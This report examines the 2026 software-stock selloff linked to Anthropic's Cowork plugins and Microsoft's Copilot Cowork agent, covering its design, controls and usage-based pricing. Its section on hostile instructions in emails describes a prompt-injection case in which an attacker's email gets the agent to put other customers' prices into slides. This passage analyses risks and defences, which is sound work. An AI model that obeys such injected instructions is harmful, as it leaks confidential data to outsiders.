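Here *R* is the share's return on a given day and *R*ₘ is the benchmark's. *β* measures how much the share usually moves with the benchmark, and *α* is the share's usual daily return when the benchmark does not move. Adding the abnormal returns for all days around the event gives the cumulative abnormal return.

For example, if a share has *α* = 0 and *β* = 1.2 and the benchmark falls 2%, the share should fall 2.4%. If the share falls 7% instead, its abnormal return is −4.6%. If its abnormal return is +1.6% the next day, its cumulative abnormal return is −3.0%.

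*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applied this method to 31 companies in three groups. Eight were vendors that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle. Sixteen were banks, insurers and payment companies that may still depend on such systems. The other seven, including Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, were the control group, and their equally weighted average return was the benchmark. Gong estimated each share's normal behaviour from roughly 100 trading days ending about 20 days before the event.

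The strongest result came around 24 February, which Gong chose because news of Anthropic's work on old code had most clearly spread by then. The table gives mean cumulative abnormal returns for three periods.

| Group | 24–25 February | 23–25 February | 19–27 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy-service vendors | −0.92% | −6.39% | −7.63% |
| Financial users | +0.26% | −2.61% | −4.80% |
| Control group | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

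Gong's main result is in the middle column. The vendors lost more than the financial companies, which makes sense because cheap modernisation takes work from the vendors but could save their customers money. But around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and the labour market, the financial companies had an abnormal return of −3.06%, while the vendors' was almost zero. Gong suggests that investors had begun to think about the cost of reorganising the financial companies.

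#### Why the result says little about the selloff

The difference between the first two columns comes from 23 February, which accounts for 5.47 of the vendors' 6.39 percentage points. IBM's 13.2% fall that day, divided among eight companies, contributes about 1.65 points before adjusting for the benchmark. Anthropic's COBOL announcement and the Citrini report both influenced trading that Monday, and the study cannot separate their effects.

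On 24 February, Anthropic's main news was what VentureBeat called "a sweeping set of enterprise capabilities" for Cowork, which had little to do with COBOL. Software shares rose on the news, including those of some companies in the control group. A rising benchmark lowers the vendors' abnormal returns even if their own shares do not fall.

Because of its benchmark, the study also cannot measure the decline in software shares. If all seven control companies had lost 10% because of Anthropic, their average abnormal return would still be zero. The study does not examine the plunge on 3 February or the release of Cowork.

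The statistical evidence is thin too. In a further test, Gong compared the 31 companies while adjusting for how often their official filings mention old technology. The vendors did 2.62 percentage points worse than the control group, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −1.95. That falls just short of the usual 5% standard of significance, which requires a t-statistic above about 2.05 in size for a sample this small. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the test counts each company as independent evidence even though the same news affected all the vendors. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory.

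### Studies of other AI releases and of the plugins

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) examined many releases together. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models, to build a weekly index of AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. They then calculated how closely each company's shares moved with the index.

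Around model releases by leading AI companies, the shares most closely tied to AI use beat the least closely tied by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9% and weakened the evidence for it. Releases therefore seem to change which companies investors prefer, but the usual effect is small compared with early February, when IGV fell 12% in four days. The companies most closely tied to AI use are also not necessarily technology companies, and retailers rank highest.

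In the same study, the difference was still 0.34% a week with the weeks of major releases excluded, compared with 0.60% for the whole period. Investors seem to change their views of AI's winners and losers gradually as well as on release days, which fits the slow decline of software shares before Cowork.

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies whose employees did more work that generative AI could assist or replace earned higher returns than other companies. AI can lower a software vendor's labour costs, but it can also make competing products cheaper. In early 2026 investors seemed to care much more about the competition than the labour savings.

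The consultancy Prometeia looked for such a change by adding 13 events between May 2025 and February 2026 to an earlier event study of S&P 500 companies. Its method adjusts for market movements, company size, and share price relative to the company's assets. The results point to a shift from boom to disruption risk, according to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*.

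The most direct test of the plugins' effect is a 2026 working paper by Green, Li and Papanikolaou. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the plugins' launch. Unlike Gong's study, the working paper covers the event that most people blame for the selloff. Its result supports the view that investors sold companies whose products agents might replace. However, comparing companies cannot show how far the plugins lowered share prices across the whole sector, and a period that starts before 30 January would include the reactions to Microsoft's and SAP's results.

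### Was the selling inconsistent?

Bank of America and other financial firms thought sentiment drove the selloff and considered it "internally inconsistent" with business fundamentals, according to the blog SaaS Tool Scout (2026). Forrester instead thought the disruption of SaaS was structural and permanent.

Healthy revenue does not prove that investors were inconsistent, because a share can lose 29% of its value without any change in forecasts for the next ten years. Gulf Times' *'AI scare trade' grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns* describes a more serious inconsistency. Investors worried both that companies were spending too much on AI and that AI would destroy established businesses. Software vendors should be safe if AI disappoints, even though the data centres may be a waste of money. If AI replaces the vendors' products, somebody should be earning a return on the data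 centres.

The two fears can still lower prices together, because investors can think both outcomes have become more likely without expecting both to happen. Imagine a company that sells software and builds data centres. It would be worth $100 billion if AI develops moderately, $70 billion if AI disappoints and $80 billion if agents replace much of its software. If investors give these outcomes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the company is worth $95 billion. If they change the probabilities to 50%, 25% and 25%, its value falls by about 8%, to $87.5 billion.

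Both fears can come true at once, because an AI company can replace a great deal of software and still earn too little if competition forces its prices down. Peterson argues more generally that AI companies may not capture the gains from a highly productive technology. In the main calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need yearly revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years to justify their valuations. A lower discount rate and higher profit margins reduce that to $733 billion. For comparison, Gartner's forecast implies total spending of about $1.17 trillion on SaaS applications in 2030.

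Many investors also acted consistently. Those who sold software shares to buy chipmakers were betting that AI would succeed at software vendors' expense. By 20 February, Bank of America itself was describing AI as a "double-edged sword" for markets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,’ BofA says*).

The criticism is more convincing for some companies, such as Okta and Cloudflare. Investors sold shares in both after the release of Claude Code Security, although a tool that finds faulty code replaces neither company's service. These sales suggest that some investors were selling shares in any company that resembled the latest target.

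### How much of the fall Anthropic can account for

IGV's decline roughly shows how much of the fall came after each release. The table starts at the fund's peak on 22 September 2025 and shows each fall as a percentage of the peak price.

| Period | Change in IGV | Points of the peak price lost | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September to 31 December 2025 | −10% | 10.0 | 31% |
| January 2026 | −15% | 13.5 | 41% |
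| 2 to 5 February 2026 | −12% | 9.2 | 28% |
| Whole period | −33% | 32.7 | 100% |

Even if the plugins caused the whole fall from 2 to 5 February, they would account for only 28% of the decline to that point. Cowork's release may explain part of January's fall, but that fall also includes losses before 12 January, reactions to company results and a drop in video game shares after Google's Project Genie. Anthropic's office tools therefore probably caused less than half of the decline in software shares from their peak. They were the most likely main cause of the steep losses at legal and data publishers on 3 February, a contributing cause at the large application vendors, and a minor one at Microsoft.

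This estimate leaves out Anthropic's earlier products. On 29 September 2025, a week after IGV peaked, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could do much more work on its own. Some of the autumn decline may reflect what investors learned about agents from such tools, although no study has tested this for software shares.

Anthropic's effect is also hard to separate from the general progress of AI agents. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues counted the tokens on OpenRouter from responses in which a model called an outside tool, a sign that it was working as an agent. The monthly total, across models from many companies, rose from 5.6 trillion in December 2025 to 21.5 trillion in February 2026. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use, and many of its customers are developers, but the growth suggests that agents were spreading quickly regardless of what Anthropic did. If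 Anthropic had not published a legal plugin in January, another company's agent could well have set off similar selling later.

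## How Copilot Cowork works and how Microsoft set it apart

On 9 March 2026, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, its answer to Claude Cowork. The agent uses the same technology as Claude Cowork to carry out tasks in Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It is part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that companies can add to their subscription to those programs. Microsoft's position was unusual among software vendors. It charges per user, so agents threaten its revenue, but its programs also hold the emails, files and calendars that an office agent needs.

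### One task from request to record

Microsoft's announcement, *Copilot Cowork*, gives four examples of work for the agent: clearing a calendar, preparing for a customer meeting, researching a company and planning a product launch. Microsoft suggests that users state the outcome, the inputs, the final result, any constraints and the approvals in a request. Suppose an account manager at a machinery maker is preparing to meet a customer on Thursday about renewing a service contract. She asks Cowork for a briefing document, a spreadsheet analysing the customer's orders and a set of slides. She tells it to start from the meeting invitation and this quarter's emails, leave out internal profit margins, and show her any email before sending it.

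Cowork finds its material through Work IQ, the layer that supplies Copilot with a user's emails, files, meetings and chats. A plain search for a customer's name might return 400 emails, three versions of a price list and a chat in which a colleague promised a discount. Work IQ has to pick out the current price list and the promise. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Jared Spataro (2026) argued that giving a model access to all this information is not enough, because the hard part is identifying what matters for the task. Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, also uses this argument as his main sales pitch.

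The agent then breaks the request into steps and loads a skill for each kind of work, such as writing Word documents or scheduling meetings. Microsoft's *Application card*, a technical description of the product, lists 14 built-in skills. Users can add up to 50 of their own as plain text files, much like the skills in Anthropic's plugins.

The work runs in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, so the manager can close her laptop. A side panel shows the progress and the files used and produced, although Microsoft notes that some operations, such as running scripts, do not appear as separate steps. If Cowork lacks information, it asks her a question with a choice of answers, and if she skips it, Cowork continues with what it has. She can send a correction while it works, pause it after the current step, or stop it mid-step.

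Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, posting in Teams or scheduling a meeting. For an email, the user sees a preview with the recipients and the text. For riskier actions, the user sees a warning of the risk level. The user can approve the action once, cancel it, or tell Cowork not to ask again about similar actions in the same conversation. When several requests are waiting, the user can approve them all with one button.

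By the end, she has the briefing document, spreadsheet and slides in her OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. Her calendar has time blocked for preparation, and a draft status email to the customer is ready.

The task also leaves a record in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. Microsoft says the audit log can show when she used Cowork, which stored files it opened and whether those files had a sensitivity label. A label such as "Confidential" can also restrict access to a file. Her mailbox keeps the prompts and responses, so the company's lawyers can search them if the customer later disputes what it was promised. If Cowork used a contract labeled "Confidential", the new briefing and slides automatically get the same label. Microsoft lists this feature for Word, PowerPoint and Outlook but not Excel, so she should check the spreadsheet's label herself.

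### What Anthropic supplied and what Microsoft added

In its announcement, Microsoft mentioned only "the technology behind Claude Cowork". But Spataro told Kahn that Copilot Cowork used a Claude model for reasoning and the same agentic harness as Claude Cowork. The table shows how the two companies divided the work at launch.

| Part | Company | Role in the meeting task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model | Anthropic | Chooses the next step and writes the text |
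| Agentic harness | Anthropic | Lets the model use tools and limits what it may do |
| Work IQ | Microsoft | Finds the relevant emails, files and chats |
| Tenant and cloud environment | Microsoft | Keeps the customer's data separate and runs the task |
| Identity and permissions | Microsoft | Limit the agent to what the manager's account may open |
| Compliance rules | Microsoft | Record the work and carry over sensitivity labels |
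| Office programs | Microsoft | Hold the finished files and calendar entries |

Anthropic therefore supplied the parts that make the product an agent. Microsoft supplied the data and controls, and added its own system instructions and filters for harmful content.

Under the contracts, Anthropic is Microsoft's subprocessor, which means it handles customer data under Microsoft's terms and oversight. Customers do not need a separate agreement with Anthropic, and Microsoft says their prompts and data do not train the underlying models.

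Spataro said that Copilot Cowork ran within the customer's tenant, but he did not say where the model ran. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, found that data sent to Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot went to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The account manager's files stayed in the tenant, but Copilot Cowork sent the necessary passages outside it for Claude to process.

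This mattered most in Europe. Microsoft excluded Claude models from the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to keep European customers' data in the region, and switched them off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. As of 12 June, Berry reported, Copilot Cowork did not work in a tenant where Anthropic was disabled, so a German company had to accept the data transfer before it could use the agent. Berry advised any company with doubts to disable Anthropic until it had answers.

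### Spataro's case against Claude Cowork

Spataro presented running in the cloud as Microsoft's main advantage. He told Reuters that Claude Cowork worked only on the user's device, which made most companies "very uncomfortable", according to Allwork.Space's *Microsoft Adds Anthropic Models To Copilot* (2026). In his interview with Kahn, he said that Copilot Cowork's not running locally was "a feature, not a bug". He called Claude Cowork a fantastic tool, but said that it could not access company data in the cloud and raised security concerns when many employees used it.

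He was mostly right about where the work ran in March, although the model itself ran in a data centre. Since then, Anthropic has moved much of the work to its own servers. Microsoft moved slightly in the other direction in June, when it let some customers' agents browse the web through Edge on the user's own computer.

His claim about company data was wrong when he made it. VentureBeat (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that Claude Cowork already had connectors to Google Drive, Slack, DocuSign and Salesforce, and Anthropic's legal plugin had included a connection to Microsoft 365 since January. Copilot Cowork's narrower advantage was that Work IQ can also use the relationships between a user's messages, meetings and files, while a connector fetches what Claude requests. That should help most when the user doesn't know which file matters. It might find the chat about the discount,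 for example, without the account manager mentioning it.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Work IQ finds better material than a connector. Microsoft compared the two in June, using the same Claude model for both, but the results it published in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* cover the cost of each task, not the accuracy of the answers.

Syracuse University's assessment of the session records on employees' laptops showed that the security concern had some basis. Anthropic's controls for administrators were still limited in March, but it added many more in April. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes role-based access, group spending limits, and support for OpenTelemetry, a standard way to send usage data to a company's monitoring software. Its *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* includes connectors to Microsoft 365, Slack and Google Workspace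 from the start of a rollout, though Cowork still required the desktop app.

Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives companies records of their employees' activity, now covers Cowork. Anthropic says cloud sessions run outside the customer's network and cannot reach private addresses on it. Few of Spataro's objections to running Cowork locally apply to the cloud version. A company comparing the two products today is mostly choosing between Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic's, and if it selects a Claude model in Copilot Cowork, it depends on Anthropic with either product.

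Spataro also told Reuters that because Copilot Cowork worked in the cloud and only on behalf of the user, "you know exactly what information it (Copilot Cowork) has access to". This is formally true, since the agent can open whatever the employee's account can open, but few employees could list all of that after ten years at a company. Someone who connects only one folder to Claude Cowork knows much more clearly what the agent can read.

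#### Who was commercialising the agent?

Spataro said that Anthropic had demonstrated the value of agents, while "Microsoft is all about commercialization". But Anthropic was already selling its agent to individuals and organisations, while Microsoft was still testing Copilot Cowork with selected customers.

Spataro's description makes more sense for large companies. They already had contracts with Microsoft, and their IT departments had spent years setting up its permissions and compliance rules. VentureBeat expected those departments to approve Copilot Cowork far more easily than a desktop agent that lets each employee decide which folders it can access. It expected Claude Cowork to appeal more to companies that use many vendors' programs, and thought some companies would use both. Anthropic gains from either choice because it sells Claude Cowork and supplies technology for Copilot Cowork.

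### Risks that remain in the cloud

Running an agent in the cloud removes some dangers. A faulty script cannot damage the account manager's laptop, and anyone who steals the laptop will not find working files the agent left there. Copilot Cowork cannot open files on the device unless she uploads them. It also cannot delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files, so an instruction such as "clean up this folder" is less dangerous than it would be with a local agent that has permission to delete. The agent can still edit a document badly, move files to the wrong place or, according to Microsoft, delete emails.

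Central records help after a mistake. If the customer receives a document it should not have seen, the company can find out which files the agent used, but only after the document has been sent.

#### Files that too many people can open

Running Cowork in the cloud doesn't fix permissions that are too broad. For example, someone in finance might have shared a spreadsheet of service costs with all staff in 2021 and forgotten about it, and no salesperson has ever looked for it. When a salesperson asks Cowork to analyse a customer's contract, it searches far more widely than a person would and may put the company's own costs on a slide without breaking any access rule. The same can happen with Claude Cowork if a user connects it to Microsoft 365.

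The account manager told Cowork to exclude profit margins, but the model may not follow that instruction, or may include a cost figure that reveals the margin. A sensitivity label that encrypts the spreadsheet is a stronger defence, because Copilot can then use the contents only if her account has the right to extract them. This works only if someone has labelled the file.

Microsoft advises companies to look for sites that too many people can access and that have risky sharing links, and to hide sensitive sites from Copilot until they are fixed. It gives administrators a tool to disable such links in bulk. When Copilot Cowork became generally available in June, it still lacked data loss prevention, rules that can stop software from using or sharing sensitive information. Microsoft listed the feature as coming soon.

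#### Hostile instructions in emails

Prompt injection is as much a problem in the cloud as on a laptop. To prepare for a customer meeting, Cowork has to read emails from outside the company, which anyone can write. An attacker who pretends to work for the customer could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to include other customers' prices in an appendix to the slides. If the agent obeys, it doesn't need to send anything itself, because the account manager may send the slides to the customer on Thursday without checking the appendix.

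Microsoft calls the approval step Cowork's primary safety mechanism and says it ensures that no irreversible action takes place without explicit consent. A preview works well for catching an email to a strange address, but less well for catching a wrong table inside an attachment, because the recipient and the message both look normal. Users can also turn off further previews of the same kind for the rest of the conversation.

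Users could struggle to give each approval enough attention. Microsoft's announcement describes users with a dozen tasks running at once. If each task needs three approvals, the user has 36 previews to read, and it becomes tempting to click the button that approves several together.

Other defences operate without the user. Microsoft filters harmful content and has tested whether attackers can manipulate the agent into emailing the wrong people or acting without approval, though the *Application card* gives no scores for these tests. Purview can flag suspected prompt injection for a company's security staff. Petri's *Microsoft Brings Copilot Cowork to General Availability with New Compliance Controls* reports that administrators can also stop Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat from using emails from external senders. A similar rule for Cowork would block the attacker's email, but also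 most of what the customer had written about the contract.

Microsoft tells users to treat the agent's documents as drafts and warns against using the agent without human review for legal filings, medical decisions or financial transactions. Microsoft also does not check users' custom skills. Anthropic sets similar limits for its legal plugin, which is unsurprising because both products started with the same model and harness.

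### From Claude alone to several models

Microsoft promoted model choice as another difference from Claude Cowork. It wrote in March that Copilot "chooses the right model for the job regardless of who built it". Spataro told Kahn that a new model took the lead at least every 60 days and that customers did not want to change vendors each time.

The promise was true of Copilot as a whole. Microsoft had already offered Claude alongside OpenAI's models in Excel and in its Researcher agent, and it added Claude to the main Copilot chat in March. But the promise was not yet true of Copilot Cowork, which used Claude by default and still gave users no choice of model on 12 June.

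Microsoft had a commercial reason to stress the variety of its AI models. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to VentureBeat, and OpenAI accounted for nearly 45% of Microsoft's cloud contract backlog, according to Allwork.Space. Investors had questioned this dependence. Adding Anthropic reduced it, but for Copilot Cowork alone, Microsoft now depended on Anthropic instead, which sold a competing agent.

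The general release on 16 June changed this only in part. The standard version ran on Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available only in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program. Microsoft also announced Cowork 1, its own model trained to do everyday tasks at a lower cost.

By November, Copilot Cowork offered several models. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) reported that Cowork had added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 within a week. Employees can choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model if their organisation allows it, or leave the choice to a setting called Auto. A separate Microsoft model then determines how much reasoning each step needs. In Frontier, Auto can also divide a task among sub-agents that run on different models. For a study of five competitors, it could research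 all five at once and combine the results in one report.

The US government version of Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft began offering in November, is the clearest evidence that the product no longer needs Claude. It uses only OpenAI models hosted in Azure Government, a separate cloud for public agencies, according to Microsoft (2026). Earlier in the year, government customers could not use Microsoft's Claude features. The new version does not show whether Microsoft can also replace the harness.

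Berry argues that model choice moves customers' dependence from the model maker to Microsoft. A company that builds its routines around Work IQ, Purview and Copilot's skills can switch from Claude to GPT in a menu, but it cannot easily take those routines to another vendor. This helps defend Microsoft against losing the interface. Employees may open Excel less often, but they give their instructions to an agent that Microsoft controls, and the AI companies become interchangeable suppliers of the models behind it.

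### Release steps and the newer agents

Microsoft introduced Copilot Cowork gradually and then made it part of a larger redesign.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Announcement, with a preview for a limited set of customers |
| 30 March | Opening to customers in the Frontier program |
| 16 June | General availability worldwide for Microsoft 365 Copilot customers |
| 25 September | Presentation of a new Copilot app with Home, Code and Autopilot |
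| 17 November | General availability of Home, start of Autopilot in Frontier |

When Cowork became generally available, Microsoft left it switched off until an administrator enabled it and chose who could use it. The release included nine plugins from outside companies, including LSEG and Morningstar, two of the data companies hit by February's selloff. As with Anthropic's partner plugins, the two companies now supplied data to an agent. Microsoft has since opened a preview for personal accounts.

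According to *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026), the September redesign followed complaints that Microsoft had too many confusing Copilot products. Home combines ordinary chat with Cowork. If a question in chat needs several steps of work, Copilot offers to hand it to Cowork. Anthropic had begun merging its own Cowork with its chat nine days earlier.

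Code lets employees who are not programmers build small apps, trackers and dashboards by describing them. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new OS for work’* that a company can host these programs inside its own tenant. If customers are going to build such tools instead of renting them, Microsoft would rather they use its product than another company's coding agent. At Ignite, its November conference, Microsoft said that Code would become generally available within weeks. Users could already build apps within Cowork.

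Autopilot, formerly called Scout, works more independently than Cowork. A user gives it a name, a role and a goal, such as following a project's deadlines and reminding colleagues of their commitments, and it keeps working while the user is away. Microsoft designed Cowork to act on the user's instructions and, at least in the version described in its *Application card*, to keep no memory of a conversation once it ended. Autopilot has its own identity, memory and workspace, and colleagues can address it in Teams and Outlook as they would a person.

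Spataro's assurance in March that the agent works only on behalf of the user therefore fits Autopilot less well. An agent with its own identity needs its own permissions, and someone has to decide what it may read and who answers for its mistakes. Spataro had told Kahn that an agent with an email address receives spam like anyone else, and "they can respond to it". To manage agents, Microsoft offers Agent 365, which lets IT departments monitor and restrict them, including those from other vendors, with the same kinds of tools they use for employees' accounts.

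Microsoft has been more cautious with Autopilot than with Cowork. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Autopilot would start with a private preview at the end of September. It reached the first Frontier customers on 17 November, and Herrera wrote that a broad release would depend on how testers rated it.

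## How Microsoft priced its agents, and how customers and investors responded

Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on the same day as Microsoft 365 E7, a more expensive subscription to its office software. E7 costs $99 per user per month and went on sale on 1 May. It adds AI and security products to E5, long the company's premium suite. Kahn gives the separate prices, and *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) describes Entra Suite.

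| Product | Purpose | Price per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | Office programs with advanced security | $60 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | AI assistant, required for Copilot Cowork | $30 |
| Agent 365 | Control of AI agents | $15 |
| Entra Suite | Network access and identity protection | $12 |
| All four bought separately | | $117 |
| E7 | | $99 |

The bundle helps Microsoft withstand a fall in seat numbers by raising the revenue from each seat. A company with 1,000 employees on E5 pays $60,000 a month at list price. If it moves everyone to E7, it pays $99,000, and it could then cut 39% of its seats and still pay Microsoft at least as much as before.

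Microsoft's profit is less well protected than its revenue, because Copilot costs money to run. The bundle also brings in much less extra revenue from the keenest customers than separate sales would. A company already paying $90 for E5 and Copilot gets Agent 365 and Entra Suite for another $9, instead of the $27 they cost separately.

Many analysts expected agents to force software companies to charge by usage. Spataro told Kahn, "I think I have the most data points of anyone in the industry," and said that "customers want per user right now". He added that this might change.

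Microsoft also gave customers more reason to buy Copilot seats. From 15 April, employees without a paid licence could no longer use Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. They kept the web chat and Copilot in Outlook. Microsoft has also cut the price of Copilot Business, its version for companies with up to 300 seats, by 15% to $18 until the end of December.

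### Charging for other companies' agents

Agent 365, which monitors and restricts agents from any vendor, extends four products that companies already use to manage people. Entra controls who can log in and what they may open, Defender scans for attacks, Purview enforces rules on data, and Intune manages devices.

A company might use a sales agent from Salesforce and another agent it built on Claude. Without a common system, its security staff would have to check each vendor's controls separately, and might not know about an agent that one department had set up by itself. Agent 365 lets the company supervise both agents alongside Microsoft's own, so Microsoft earns money even when a competitor supplies the agent.

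After two months of preview, the Agent 365 registry held tens of millions of agents, more than 500,000 of them within Microsoft. These figures don't measure how much work the agents do.

The price of Agent 365 depends on the number of licensed employees, not the number of agents. A company with 1,000 licensed employees and 5,000 agents pays $15,000 a month. If it cuts 200 of those employees and doubles the number of agents, it pays $12,000, even though it has more agents to supervise. Agent 365 brings in revenue from rivals' agents, but that revenue still depends on customers' headcount.

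On 16 June, Microsoft added a charge that varies with agents' activity. *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (Foley, 2026) reports that customers now pay when their own agents call the Work IQ interface and when a third-party agent reads Microsoft 365 data through it. SAP has taken steps toward similar charges on its own systems.

### How Microsoft bills a Cowork task

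Copilot Cowork became generally available on the same day, and Microsoft began charging for its use. Customers need the $30 Copilot licence and also pay for each task. NPI (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on software purchases, says the licence includes no Cowork use. E7 includes the same licence, so its $99 price does not cover Cowork tasks either.

Microsoft bills in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each on the pay-as-you-go plan. Customers that commit to a volume in advance get a discount. Four inputs determine how many credits a task uses:

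- **Model use** depends on which model does the work and how much it reads and writes.
- **Context retrieval** is the search for relevant material through Work IQ.
- **Tool calls** are actions in other programs, such as creating a spreadsheet or looking up a calendar.
- **Runtime** is how long the task runs in Microsoft's cloud.

Two similar requests can therefore cost quite different amounts. Preparing for a meeting with a new customer may mean reading ten emails, while preparing for one with a customer of ten years may mean reading thousands. Switching to a cheaper model lowers only the charge for model use. If model use accounts for 420 credits of a 700-credit task and another model costs half as much, the task still uses 490 credits.

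Microsoft sorts tasks into three sizes. The credit ranges and examples below come from *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026).

| Size | Credits | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 300 | Up to $3 | A weekly status update from a few sources |
| Medium | Up to 700 | Up to $7 | A briefing, spreadsheet and slides for a meeting |
| Heavy | More than 700 | More than $7 | Analysis of months of product data, with reports |

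The account manager in the previous section gave Cowork a medium task, preparing for a meeting. Suppose she has Cowork prepare for one such meeting and write one status update each week, and analyse a year of orders once a month. The analysis uses 1,500 credits. The table shows her bill for four weeks if each of the other tasks uses the maximum credits for its size.

| Item | Number | Credits | Cost |
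|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot licence | 1 | | $30 |
| Status updates | 4 | 1,200 | $12 |
| Meeting preparations | 4 | 2,800 | $28 |
| Analysis of orders | 1 | 1,500 | $15 |
| Total | | 5,500 | $85 |

Her employer pays almost twice as much for her tasks as for her Copilot licence, and also pays for her ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. With E7, the total would be $99 + $55 = $154.

Microsoft's own example is cheaper. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026) reports Microsoft's claim that 4,000 credits a month pay for weekly meeting preparation, weekly inbox sorting, weekly reviews of sales risks, two responses to requests for proposals and a set of customer slides. That is about 15 tasks at an average of 267 credits, within the range for light tasks, although Microsoft classifies meeting preparation as a medium task. Either many tasks cost far less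 than the maximum or the example understates the cost, so measuring a few weeks of its own use would help a company set a budget.

#### A budget for a whole company

Budgeting was the question Microsoft heard most often from customers before the June release. It suggests dividing employees into groups with similar habits. Each group's monthly cost is

users × (light tasks × light price + medium tasks × medium price + heavy tasks × heavy price).

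At a hypothetical company with 1,000 Copilot licences, 700 employees each run two light tasks a month at $3 per task, 250 spend $40 each, and 50 spend $250 each on frequent, demanding work. The company pays $4,200 for the first group, $10,000 for the second and $12,500 for the third. These monthly usage charges total $26,700, close to the $30,000 the company pays for licences, and 5% of employees account for almost half of the usage charges.

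Under a flat price, Microsoft would have to cover the cost of those 50 people's use. Credits pass that cost to the customer, who has to decide whether the work is worth the money. Administrators can set limits for the whole company, a group or one person, and an employee who runs out can request more credits in Cowork.

#### Microsoft's price comparison with Claude Cowork

Microsoft says that a prompt in Copilot Cowork costs 30–40% less on average than the same prompt in Claude Cowork with Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector. Its staff made 125 test runs with 12 prompts, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both products. If Work IQ finds the right files with less searching, Claude processes less text, which could explain such a difference.

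But the comparison is of little use for estimating a buyer's total bill, because it covers only the cost per prompt and leaves out the $30 licence. Microsoft calculated Claude Cowork's cost from the per-token rates that developers pay, whereas many people use it under a subscription with a usage limit. Someone who stays within the limit of a $20 Pro plan pays nothing extra for another task. Microsoft also chose the prompts and ran the tests itself.

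### The line between everyday work and agents

With the new Copilot app in September, Microsoft explained more clearly what the licence covers. The monthly fee still covers everyday work, such as summarising a document or turning a meeting transcript into bullet points. Cowork, Code, Autopilot and parts of Copilot in SharePoint use credits, according to *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026).

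Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, defended the fixed fee for everyday work by criticising rivals that charge for such work by use. "When every task has a meter, companies may ration access," she said. The same objection applies to Cowork. An employee who knows that a failed attempt costs $7 may not experiment with it, and a manager with a tight budget may give access only to a few people.

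Even for everyday work, licensed users can choose certain advanced models only up to a set amount, though Microsoft says most never reach it. After that, they can switch to the Auto setting at no extra cost. Since November, they can also keep using their preferred model and pay by use, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026).

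Microsoft planned to turn on usage billing by default from 2 November for new Copilot Business subscriptions bought through its partners, the outside firms that sell and manage Microsoft products. It first postponed the change to 1 December. On 4 November it delayed the change again, to between January and March 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*). Usage billing is already available to these customers, but an administrator has to set it up.

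Once the default takes effect, each user will have a limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, a month unless the partner changes it, and partners can set it to zero. At the default limit, a customer with 100 users could run up a bill of $4,000 a month without anyone having chosen a budget. The account manager's smaller tasks would use up her 4,000 credits, leaving none for the analysis of orders.

### What usage billing means for the per-seat model

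Microsoft started usage billing only three months after Spataro said customers wanted per-user pricing. He may well have been right, since customers kept asking how to budget for variable prices and partners wanted more time before the default changed. The more likely reason for the switch is the cost of serving heavy users.

An article in the Miami Herald takes the same view and connects the new pricing with Microsoft's interest in using cheaper models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in Cowork. It argues that an agent would not be profitable at a flat price, or if it used expensive models at every step. Microsoft had already moved GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, to usage-based billing on 1 June.

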